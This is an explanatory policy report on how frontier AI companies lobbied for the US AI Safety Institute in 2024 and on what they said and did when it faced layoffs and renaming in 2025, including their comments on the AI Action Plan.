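# How frontier AI firms responded to the 2025 cuts and renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

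## What the institute did and what the firms had said about it before 2025

The US AI Safety Institute was a small federal office that tested advanced artificial intelligence models and worked on voluntary guidance for testing them. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards and has no power to regulate. In February 2025 the institute's director left and layoffs threatened its staff. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its task. Its work most directly affected the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. During 2024 all of these except xAI asked Congress in writing to give the office a permanent legal basis. This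 report compares those requests with what the companies said and did a year later.

### Origin, powers and money

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute at the start of November 2023, in the same week that President Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. The order gave the department duties that the institute was to help carry out. The institute would develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks. It also planned to cooperate with the British government's own AI Safety Institute.

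The institute could publish guidelines and run tests, but it could not compel a company to provide a model, fine anyone or stop a release. It depended on cooperation, which it sought in its first months through a consortium of more than 200 companies and other organizations. Reuters' *US says leading AI companies join safety consortium to address risks* (2024) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the members.

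The institute's budget was small. According to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, Congress set aside up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 to establish the institute, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented the sum as a down payment. Republicans had helped to obtain it. *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), from Senator Todd Young's office, lists two senators from each party who had written to appropriators in its favor.

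The institute got access to unreleased models through voluntary testing agreements with individual developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before public release and keep access afterwards, and for joint research on how to measure models' capabilities and risks and reduce those risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement mentions no power to delay or block a release, so a developer could release its model even if it rejected the suggestions. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* reports that by that autumn, testing before release had begun under both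 agreements, and a national security memorandum in October had given the institute further duties.

### The bills and the letters of 2024

Members of both parties tried that year to write the institute into law, a step known as codification. In the Senate, Democrat Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Republican Todd Young led the Future of AI Innovation Act. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu led the AI Advancement and Reliability Act.

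The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the two bills in its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024). The Senate bill kept the name AI Safety Institute, let the office appoint 30 staff under a hiring authority that ran until 2035, and specified no funding amount. The House bill provided for 15 appointments until 2029, $10 million for fiscal 2025 and an end date six years after enactment. It also called the office the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Its sponsors, a bipartisan pair, had dropped "safety" from the name months before the Trump administration did. Both bills denied the head of the office any enforcement authority, and the House bill barred federal and state governments from regulating a company with information it had handed over. The Future of Life Institute preferred the Senate's name because it matched those of similar bodies abroad,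 and it expected the reliance on voluntary cooperation to limit what either bill could achieve.

Three joint letters asked Congress for funding or for a law establishing the institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) helped organize the April letter, and more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups signed it, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. They asked Congress to meet NIST's full request for $47.7 million in additional funding for AI research, standards and testing across the agency, only part of which would have gone to the institute. They welcomed the first $10 million but warned that Congress had just cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent.

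At the end of July, two days before the Senate committee took up the Cantwell-Young bill, more than 45 organizations urged its passage. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*, they argued that the institute's guidelines would be a foundation for wide adoption of AI, and that without such an office the United States might cede leadership to countries already writing their own standards. They also said a statute would guarantee companies of all sizes a continuing voice in the standards. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI signed again, and Meta joined them.

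The October letter drew the widest support from the developers. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, organized it. ITI and ARI (2024) and more than 60 co-signatories asked the leaders of both chambers to agree on a final text before the end of the year. They mentioned both bills approvingly and said they wanted an office that did research and "pre-deployment testing and evaluation". Anthropic and Google signed for the first time.

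| Developer | April: money for NIST's AI work | July: codification | October: codification before year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | signed | signed | signed |
| Microsoft | signed | signed | signed |
| OpenAI | signed | signed | signed |
| Meta | did not sign | signed | signed |
| Anthropic | did not sign | did not sign | signed |
| Google | did not sign | did not sign | signed |
| xAI | did not sign | did not sign | did not sign |

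A company's absence from the letters is weak evidence of opposition. Anthropic did not sign the July letter, yet a month later NIST announced that the company would let the institute test its models. xAI's absence is also weak evidence, because the letters don't show whether the organizers approached the company. Musk had also supported a California bill to regulate AI, which the state's governor vetoed that September, so he did not consistently oppose AI legislation.

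Watson (2024), in *OpenAI supports key senate bills shaping AI regulation*, reported that Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, had also endorsed the Senate bill in a LinkedIn post in the week of the committee vote. She wrote that OpenAI had "consistently supported the mission of the institute" and that the bill would give the institute the backing of Congress.

Companies risked little by giving this support. The sitting administration had created the institute, so they could back it without contradicting the president. The bills had sponsors in both parties, and neither would have required developers to do anything.

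### Why codification failed

The committee had pulled the Senate bill from a scheduled vote in May, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that before the July session Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the bill's text. The replacement was a ten-year moratorium on Biden's executive order and anything like it. No other senator supported it, and the committee approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July. Cruz had more support on other points. Young was the only Republican to vote against his proposal to require both chambers' approval before agencies signed international agreements on AI, according to Communications Daily (2024).

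Cruz first objected to the bill's origins in Biden's AI policy. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes him as saying that the bill took the authorities Biden had given NIST and codified "a radical AI Safety Institute", which White House political officials and people from big technology companies would run. He complained that NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of social biases as risks. He saw the institute as part of the Democratic program, one that the next president could not undo if the bill passed.

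Cruz also argued, in an opening statement the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, that well-connected AI firms exaggerate the dangers of their own products and ask the government to save them from themselves. He said they place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write rules that shield them from smaller competitors, then applaud the bureaucracy that results. Cruz called this "regulatory capture", the term for an agency coming to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. On this view, companies signing a letter in support was a reason to vote no.

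Neither bill created a regulator, so the charge of heavy-handed regulation fits the texts poorly. Cruz could reply that voluntary standards tend to become expected practice, and that large companies have the staff to shape them. The July signatories had themselves promoted a say in the standards as a benefit of the bill, though they wanted it for businesses of every size. The capture argument therefore had some basis in what the supporters said, and more lobbying by the developers would only have strengthened it.

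The November election removed most of the bill's remaining chances of passing. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found that lawmakers of both parties, especially Republicans, still hoped a version could pass in the final weeks of the session, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. The National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) notes that the defense bill's text, released on 7 December, left out many of the AI bills awaiting inclusion. Axios' *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024) reported that the stopgap spending bill later that month also left them out.

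Schumer said that he and the Republican speaker of the House had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. He had a partisan interest in that account, but Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) similarly reports that a few Republican holdouts in the Senate, including Cruz, kept measures with broad bipartisan and industry backing out of must-pass bills. Young promised to reintroduce his measure and said he was "happy to call it something else" if that would satisfy the objectors.

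### An office without a statute

At the start of 2025, the institute depended on an executive order, annual appropriations and the Commerce Department's support. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the order. Repeal would not necessarily have closed the institute, but it would have removed the basis for the duties the department had set it up to carry out. The department could then rename the institute, change its tasks or reduce its staff without asking Congress. A statute would have fixed the institute's existence and functions in law, and an administration would have needed a vote in Congress to abolish them. Even with a statute, Congress could have withheld money and an administration could have left posts empty.

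The institute's future was undecided in December 2024. Six weeks after the election, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other organizations were still pressing lawmakers to fund it and make it permanent. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) quoted Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, praising NIST as an efficient provider of technical services to the whole government. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said many Republicans liked NIST but saw "the AI safety movement" as a progressive cause.

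### Four kinds of response

A developer that watches an administration cut or rename such an office can respond in four broad ways, and each leaves different evidence behind.

A firm can defend the office in its own name through a public statement, a filing or a signature that asks the government to keep it, fund it or establish it in law. Makanju's post is a clear example. The company signatures on the 2024 letters also count, although signing a text with 60 others commits a firm to less than writing one alone.

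A developer can leave the institute's defense to a trade association, which lobbies for its member companies. ITI, TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), BSA and the Consumer Technology Association all signed the October letter alongside the developers. When only the association signs, as with some of the 2025 letters, no single company has to answer for the request. A developer that belongs to the association helps pay for the advocacy, but it may not have asked for it or may not agree with every line.

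Companies lobby privately through meetings, calls and draft language. US disclosure rules require them to report how much they spend on lobbying, which bills they lobby on and which agencies they lobby, but not which side they take. Outsiders therefore usually learn what a company asked for through journalists' sources or the participants.

A developer can also welcome the change or acquiesce in it. If it openly praises the new name or a narrower mandate, it has taken a position. If it acquiesces, it keeps working with the office on the new terms without objecting, which it may do because it agrees, is cautious or wants to keep its access to the government. Silence is even harder to classify, because a firm that published nothing in February 2025 may have lobbied hard for the institute or not at all. Only a disclosure, a leak or a later statement can show which.

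## February 2025: the director leaves, layoffs threaten and the firms say little

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute continued to operate. Over the next six weeks, its director left, the administration dropped its staff from the US delegation to an international AI summit, and journalists reported that most of the staff would soon lose their jobs. The mass layoffs never reached the institute, but while they looked likely, advocacy groups, academics and former officials objected publicly under their own names. The press recorded almost no comment from the companies that had asked Congress a few months earlier to make the institute permanent.

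### Kelly's departure and the Paris summit

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), left on 5 February, a year after her appointment. She wrote on LinkedIn that she was "confident that AISI's future is bright" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025), but the administration had not made its plans for the office clear. NIST also had no permanent director. Laurie Locascio had stepped down at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards (Meyer, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, 2025).

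Two days after Kelly left, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had canceled trips to the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February for staff from the institute, other Commerce officials and officials from the Department of Homeland Security. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two officials from the White House science office. In Paris, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Axios reported that observers took the remark as a sign that the institute's focus would change even if it kept all its staff.

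Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, had sounded friendlier. At his confirmation hearing in January, Meyer noted, he praised NIST's scientists and their grasp of AI, and said he wanted a light-touch approach, with the United States setting standards that the rest of the world follows. An office that wrote voluntary guidance could fit that policy. But Lutnick had also said he would review the department's AI initiatives, so a company could have found support for either outcome in his remarks.

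### 497 expected job losses, 73 dismissals

On 19 February Axios reported in *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that all its probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. These are federal workers in their first year or two in a post, and agencies can dismiss them more easily than established staff. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was new, and Axios concluded that the cuts would gut it.

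Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) was more careful that day. It reported that some employees had received verbal notices, but that officials had not finally decided how many would go, and that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". Neither outlet gave a number for the institute. The prediction that it would lose most of its staff was based on how many were on probation, and no one had published a list of names or posts.

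By 27 February, sources had told Axios that NIST might spare technical staff, which would protect everyone at the institute. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. Axios (2025), citing anonymous sources, reported that 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidize domestic chipmaking under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same two figures, also from anonymous sources.

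| | Expected on 19 February | Reported by 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| NIST as a whole | 497 job losses | 73 dismissals |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of staff working on manufacturing incentives and 67% of those working on research | 42 of the 73 dismissals |
| AI Safety Institute | loss of most staff | no known dismissals |

These reports document only one departure from the institute, Kelly's. If the whole staff counted as technical, as Axios' sources said, then none of the 73 worked there. That conclusion combines two anonymous accounts, and nobody has published before-and-after headcounts to check it. It also leaves out anyone who resigned during the two weeks when dismissal seemed imminent, and their number is unknown. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) said the office had narrowly avoided major cuts.

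It is less clear why the institute escaped the layoffs. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits pushback in Congress, general support in the tech industry and the staff's technical expertise. A federal court in California had also ruled that the government's personnel agency could not order other agencies to fire people. That ruling doesn't explain why the institute's staff stayed, because it concerned departments other than Commerce, and NIST dismissed the 73 anyway.

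The institute was still at risk in early March. Trump had ordered a review, due on 6 March, of Biden-era national security memoranda, including one that made the institute the government's primary contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. Federal funding would run out on 14 March unless Congress acted, and the Commerce Department was still deciding on further cuts.

### Who objected by name

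Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the digital rights nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, told Meyer that eliminating the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive, because it coordinated work that the entire industry needed. Brad Carson, president of ARI, the advocacy group behind the October 2024 letter, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China".

Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, criticized the choice to fire the newest employees. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), he argued that the government had only recently begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts were new arrivals from the private sector. He argued that firing the newest employees would therefore remove the people who could recognize when a model posed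 nuclear or biological risks. He thought the savings would be trivial.

Jim Secreto, a former deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, told Axios that Trump and Lutnick would need skilled nonpartisan staff even if they wanted a different policy. Another former Commerce official, who had worked closely with the institute and spoke to Axios anonymously, warned that the government would come to regret knowing less about the world's most powerful models.

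Academics mostly argued that the layoffs would damage Trump's own plans. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Hill that the administration's talk of American leadership was a Trojan horse for dismantling federal responsibility and funding. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) disputed the argument that removing cautious staff would speed up AI development. He replied that NIST carries out technical work under policies that others set, so losing its experts would slow those policies without changing the country's priorities. But he found cuts at the institute less surprising than cuts elsewhere in NIST, since the Biden administration had built the institute around reducing risk.

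The offices of Senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Chuck Schumer declined to comment when the news broke. About a week later, sources told Axios that Republican senators Young, Rounds and Jerry Moran had objected to gutting the agency. Democrat John Hickenlooper, a co-sponsor of Young's bill to write the institute into law, said publicly that weakening NIST would "cede ground to China". A spokesman for Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, supported Trump's changes and said the institute rested on an "alarmist notion" that AI is unsafe.

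### What the developers said and did

Reports from those weeks in Axios, Bloomberg Government, Fortune and Nextgov quote no executive or spokesperson from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI on the planned layoffs. None of the seven companies is known to have made a statement defending the institute or welcoming the cuts between 19 February and the dismissals of 3 March.

This finding is limited because an executive may have defended the institute in a post or interview that those outlets didn't pick up. The reporters also mention only one request to a developer for comment, made to xAI on 4 March about its own agreement with the institute, and xAI did not immediately respond. Even so, there is a large contrast with 2024, when OpenAI's Anna Makanju spoke up over a committee vote, a much smaller event than the possible loss of most of the institute's staff.

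Anthropic came closest to publicly supporting the institute. When it announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, it said that the institute and its British counterpart had tested the model before release. Anthropic did not use the announcement to ask the administration to preserve the institute, and the testing may have taken place before anyone outside government knew of the planned layoffs.

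Sources told Axios for a 27 February report that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments and that the institute was still doing national security work on frontier models. Axios did not say which commitments they meant, but the context suggests the testing arrangements.

A company that publicly defends an office risks annoying the people deciding the office's future. It can keep a testing agreement without taking a side, since that only involves dealing with the office's staff. Whatever the company thinks of the layoffs, it may simply see no reason to cancel an agreement that requires little of it. If the administration had closed the institute, the agreement would have lapsed without the company doing anything.

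Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic pulled out in February. If either had, officials could have argued that the institute no longer had a function. Their continued cooperation is therefore good evidence that the companies were not trying to get rid of the institute, though it does little to show that they were trying to save it.

### Elon Musk as cost-cutter and developer

Musk owned xAI, a frontier developer, and was also the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the unit behind many of the federal workforce cuts. He therefore had influence over the staffing of an office that tested his competitors' models. Green-Lowe tried to use this to the institute's advantage. A week earlier Musk had bid $97 billion for control of OpenAI, saying he wanted to return it to a focus on safety, and Green-Lowe urged DOGE to show the same concern by keeping NIST's AI experts.

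xAI turned out to have an agreement with the institute as well. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, disclosed it on a podcast on 4 March, and sources told Axios that the two sides had negotiated and signed it before Biden left office. Unlike the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody had announced it. Two weeks earlier Meyer had written that xAI had not signed up to help the institute, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had done about a year before. He was probably referring to the institute's consortium, in which case both accounts can be true.

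It was unclear whether xAI had ever given the institute its Grok model to test, but some industry observers and former officials told Axios that the agreement was a good sign for the office, presumably because Musk would be less likely to close a partner of his own company. Axios described DOGE's efforts as taking aim at the institute but reported no decision by Musk himself to cut or spare it. Musk's roles at DOGE and xAI created a conflict of interest, but it is not known whether or how he acted on it.

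Throughout 2024, xAI had appeared to be the only developer keeping its distance from the institute, but given the hidden agreement, that may have been wrong for at least part of the year. The Commerce Department did not publicly announce a testing agreement with xAI until May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### Kelly joins Anthropic

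Kelly went to work for Anthropic, which had signed its testing agreement with the institute while she was director. She was there by the end of May 2025, when *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) described a White House meeting at which officials complained about the company's hiring of former Biden staff and mentioned her by name. The month she started is less certain. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* says March, but it is a political gossip newsletter item that omits her year at the institute. A biography published by Fortune (2025) in December gives her title as Head of Beneficial Deployments.

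Her move is weak evidence of Anthropic's view of the layoffs. She had resigned two weeks before news of them broke, and a company can want a former director's experience without having a position on her old office. If anything, the appointment made it harder for Anthropic to defend the institute, because Cruz, who already accused AI companies of regulatory capture, could have pointed to it. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company's hiring of several former Biden officials that year also aggravated the administration's AI staff.

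### Why the companies may have kept quiet

The firms plausibly feared retaliation, though the best evidence for this comes from later in the year. In October, Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) explained that an AI company that fell out with Trump could lose government contracts and a say in the policies that would shape its business. By then the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had criticized Anthropic, and its chief executive had responded with a list of points on which the company and the administration agreed.

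None of this shows that fear kept anyone quiet in February. The administration wanted a ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic lobbied Congress against it that spring, so the company would oppose the White House when it cared enough about an issue. Internal messages could show that fear was the motive, as could an account from a policy employee who wanted to speak out but whose superiors refused.

The companies may instead have expected the institute to survive. Their technical teams worked with its staff and could have learned before Axios that NIST would spare technical employees. Lutnick's praise for NIST also suggested that the institute would survive. Outsiders were far more pessimistic. On 20 February Meyer wrote that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for". Confidence in the institute's survival is therefore a plausible explanation mainly for companies with good contacts inside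 the Commerce Department. A record of what Commerce officials told them between 19 and 27 February would do much to test this.

Some developers may have left the response to their trade associations. Axios reported in *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* that the associations TechNet and SIIA joined a letter to Lutnick on 10 March warning against downsizing NIST. ARI had sent a separate letter the week before, supporting the institute by name. Both letters came after the threat of layoffs had peaked, which counts against this explanation unless the drafting began in February. Emails in which a developer asked its association to step in would be strong evidence for the explanation.

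Companies may also have applied pressure privately. Axios listed the tech industry's "general support" among the reasons the institute survived, but did not say which companies had expressed it or to whom. The offices of Senators Young and Rounds declined to comment, yet both senators pushed back, according to the later account. A developer could also have pushed back without saying so publicly, but Axios's claim is too vague to credit any particular company with doing so.

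The remaining explanation is that the firms were indifferent to the institute's fate, or at least gave it low priority. The industry had larger worries, such as tariffs, and Axios (2025) observed in early March that most major AI companies had backed Trump's second term at its start. The institute was small, had no power to block a model release, and was not essential to any of them. Frazier suggested that AI companies might even gain influence over the direction of the technology if the government lost its experts and Congress failed to replace them.

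Companies also had no bill to endorse. Young was waiting for the administration's plans before reintroducing his, and Jay Obernolte had not yet reintroduced the House version. In 2024 companies had only to sign a letter that someone else had organized about an existing bill. Even a company that wanted the institute to continue might not have been willing to start the defense itself in February 2025, within days and against a president who had just taken office.

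These explanations can all be true of different companies, or of different people within one company. Indifference is the easiest to check from outside, because an indifferent company would leave the institute out even when officials asked what it wanted. The White House was taking public comments on its AI plan until 15 March, so each developer could easily ask for the institute by name.

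## March 2025: what each developer asked the White House to do with the institute

In its comments on the AI Action Plan, which the White House was preparing for the summer, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the institute. OpenAI's comments suggested "reimagining" it as part of a wider arrangement in which companies that cooperated with the federal government would be exempt from some state AI laws. Google asked NIST to continue much of the institute's work but did not mention the institute. Press accounts of the comments from Microsoft, Meta and Amazon mention no request about the institute.

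The White House science office opened the consultation on 6 February, under an order Trump had signed in January, and closed it on 15 March. It invited companies, universities, trade groups, state and local governments and the public to propose priorities for the plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, counted 10,068 comments. They became public on 24 April, according to its *Comments Received in Response to* (2025).

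The consultation gave every developer the same opportunity to say what it wanted done with the institute while its future was still undecided. The dismissals at NIST had apparently spared the institute, but the Commerce Department was considering further cuts. Companies knew that outsiders might read their answers, and OpenAI and Google both marked their comments as approved for public release. The comments therefore show what the companies were willing to request publicly, but the companies may have asked for more or less in private.

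### Anthropic asks the government to preserve the institute

Anthropic (2025) filed its recommendations on 6 March, three days after the dismissals at NIST and a week before OpenAI and Google. The first, in a group about the government's ability to test powerful models, was to "Preserve the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce". Anthropic wanted the government to build on the agreements the institute had signed with AI companies, including Anthropic, and to improve outside testing of AI systems for national security risks.

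Three more requests covered what such testing would need. The first was for NIST to design national security evaluations with the developers, the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and to write a protocol for applying them systematically. The second was for the government to have access to classified cloud services and to computers on its own premises. The third was for the government to build a team with expertise in both AI and national security, which would look for vulnerabilities and assess systems already in use. The second request presumably arose because a test of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may itself contain secret information, and officials could not run it on an ordinary commercial service.

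Anthropic made these requests because it expected "powerful AI" as early as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone for days or weeks. It predicted dramatic advances over the next two to four years in areas including biological weapons and cybersecurity. In its own tests, Anthropic had already found "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's capacity to support parts of biological weapons development, and it had confirmed them in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. It also wanted the government to be able to test foreign models quickly, and cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons.

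In February Anthropic had mentioned the institute's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet only in a product announcement. About ten days later it cited the same tests as a reason to keep the institute. The argument has a weakness, because a developer that warns about its own product also advertises how capable the product is, and so has a reason to exaggerate. Cruz had accused AI companies of doing this. Outside testing partly answers that accusation, since it lets someone other than the developer check the claim.

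Anthropic also wrote that if evidence emerged that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "like Anthropic" should be required to test for them. Testing would be voluntary at first, while the government built the capacity to produce that evidence and deliberate about it. In the testing section, Anthropic did not define a critical risk, specify who would decide that one existed, or say whether a bad result should stop a release.

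This passage probably made it harder to win over the institute's critics. Cruz could object more easily to a voluntary scheme if its supporters described compulsory testing as a possible next step. Anthropic included the passage anyway, in a submission to an administration that had asked how to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", which suggests that the company was not only trying to please the White House.

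The four requests include no budget for the institute and no call for a statute, although Anthropic had signed the October 2024 letter that asked for a statute. In the same submission, Anthropic did ask for more funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It may not have asked for institute funding because, in early March, an office facing cuts needed to survive before anyone could discuss its growth.

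Anthropic's submission sought to save the institute, but the company's public summary of it, which lists national security testing first among six areas, doesn't mention the institute. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a technology newsletter column whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, observed that the company used the word "safety" only in connection with the institute. The column argued that Anthropic otherwise described AI's risks in terms of national security to make them acceptable to the administration.

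Even with this adjustment, Anthropic made the clearest defense of the institute that any developer is known to have made that spring. It named the institute, asked the government to keep it in its existing department, and demanded nothing in return. Anthropic had an interest in compulsory tests, since they would also bind its competitors and it already had the staff to prepare for them, but it would have had to meet the same requirement.

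### OpenAI's "front door" to the federal government

Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's proposals to the White House on 13 March. The institute appears in the first section, headed "Preemption", the legal term for a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. He warned that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation and that China could benefit, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

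His solution was a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it in coordination with the "AI Czar", David Sacks. Companies would get a single "front door" to the government, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". The office serving as the front door would coordinate expertise from all the agencies concerned with national security and economic competitiveness, so that a developer would not have to approach each separately. The institute already did part of this job because a Biden-era memorandum had made it the primary contact for developers on voluntary testing. OpenAI's proposal would have extended that role well beyond testing.

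Under the proposal, companies would first give the government information and access. Large developers and start-ups could take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", which would keep officials informed about AI risks and capabilities useful to the national interest. Federal agencies could set up facilities on their secure premises for testing and for "sandboxes", controlled environments where companies can experiment.

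The government would use this cooperation to compare American systems with those of competitors and to check foreign models for back doors. It would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting against their national security risks. Most of this resembled work the institute did or planned. OpenAI left out the institute's less military tasks, such as finding ways to authenticate AI-generated content.

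In return, companies would receive tools and classified threat intelligence to help them defend against economic espionage by China and reduce the risk that people will use their models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The government would also make it easier for participants to win federal contracts, including for national security projects. It would protect the information they shared and remove barriers to their own work in national security fields.

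The most valuable return for participating companies would be "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's example of such regulation was SB 1047, the California bill that Musk had supported and the governor had vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and would have let the state sue over serious harm.

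The size of this benefit is unclear. Lehane complained about all 781 bills, many of which had nothing to do with the security of frontier models. Insurance Journal noted that states were considering measures on everything from deepfakes to bias. But the protection Lehane requested covered only state rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that joined a voluntary federal program. The same state law could therefore have applied to one developer and not to its competitor.

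Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House could have told the Commerce Department to reorganize the institute and shared more intelligence with companies, but it could not have overridden state laws through its plan. If the administration had accepted the proposal at once, companies might have shared their models for years while Congress failed to agree on the preemption they were meant to get in return.

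OpenAI was already giving the institute access to its models under its 2024 testing agreement, and had received no relief from state law in exchange. The proposal would therefore have rewarded OpenAI for access it already provided, while giving developers without an agreement a reason to sign one. Lehane did not threaten to end OpenAI's cooperation if Congress refused to act.

He was more direct in an interview on the day he filed, saying that companies could deal with the federal government mainly through the institute, according to Insurance Journal. He said "part of the incentive for doing that" should be that companies would not have to go through "the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than federal oversight. The institute's role is firmer here than in the written proposal, which included the word "perhaps", but the description of that role is the reporter's paraphrase.

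OpenAI (2025) published a summary that day proposing a voluntary partnership and relief from "overly burdensome state laws". Like Anthropic's summary, it did not mention the institute.

### Google and the Frontier Model Forum ask for the work

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated 13 March, is 12 pages long and never names the institute. Google complained that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, and welcomed signs of change under Trump. But it encouraged the Commerce Department, and NIST in particular, to continue its work on standards and "critical frontier security work". It also wanted the government to keep the ability to evaluate frontier models in areas where officials know things that companies do not, such as national security and the risk of biological or nuclear weapons.

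Google proposed four tasks for Commerce and NIST. They could create voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks, write guidelines for "responsible scaling" (tightening precautions as models become more capable), develop safety benchmarks and protective measures, such as ways to make models resistant to tampering, and help private AI evaluation companies get established. The first three were clearly part of the job the Commerce Department had created the institute to do.

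Google had a commercial reason to want government testing. It feared that foreign governments would demand their own tests before letting a product into their markets, so it asked the United States to promote "home government" testing, an approach it called "test once, run everywhere". An American developer would work with American officials on a narrow, scientifically rigorous assessment of its most capable models, and other countries would then accept the result without repeating the test.

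Google's idea only works if the United States has testers whom other governments trust. Without them, foreign officials would have no American results to accept, and Google would face the separate tests it wanted to avoid. The proposal therefore gave the administration a trade argument for keeping the institute's technical staff, though Google did not make that argument itself.

Elsewhere in its comments, Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Action Plan Responses* described this request as similar to OpenAI's. The two had the same aim, but Google did not offer access to its models in exchange, and its version would have protected companies whether or not they worked with federal testers. In its public summary, Google also keeps the subjects apart, asking for preemption in the paragraph on investment and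 for protocols on the risks of frontier systems in the paragraph on international policy.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that develops safety and security practices for advanced AI, filed a day after Google. Its members were all the developers in this comparison except xAI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025) asks the government to "continue to support and invest in" AI measurement, AI risk management and the expertise both require. The Forum considered NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories well placed to improve the science of evaluation. It also supported voluntary programs in which government experts evaluate models before and after release.

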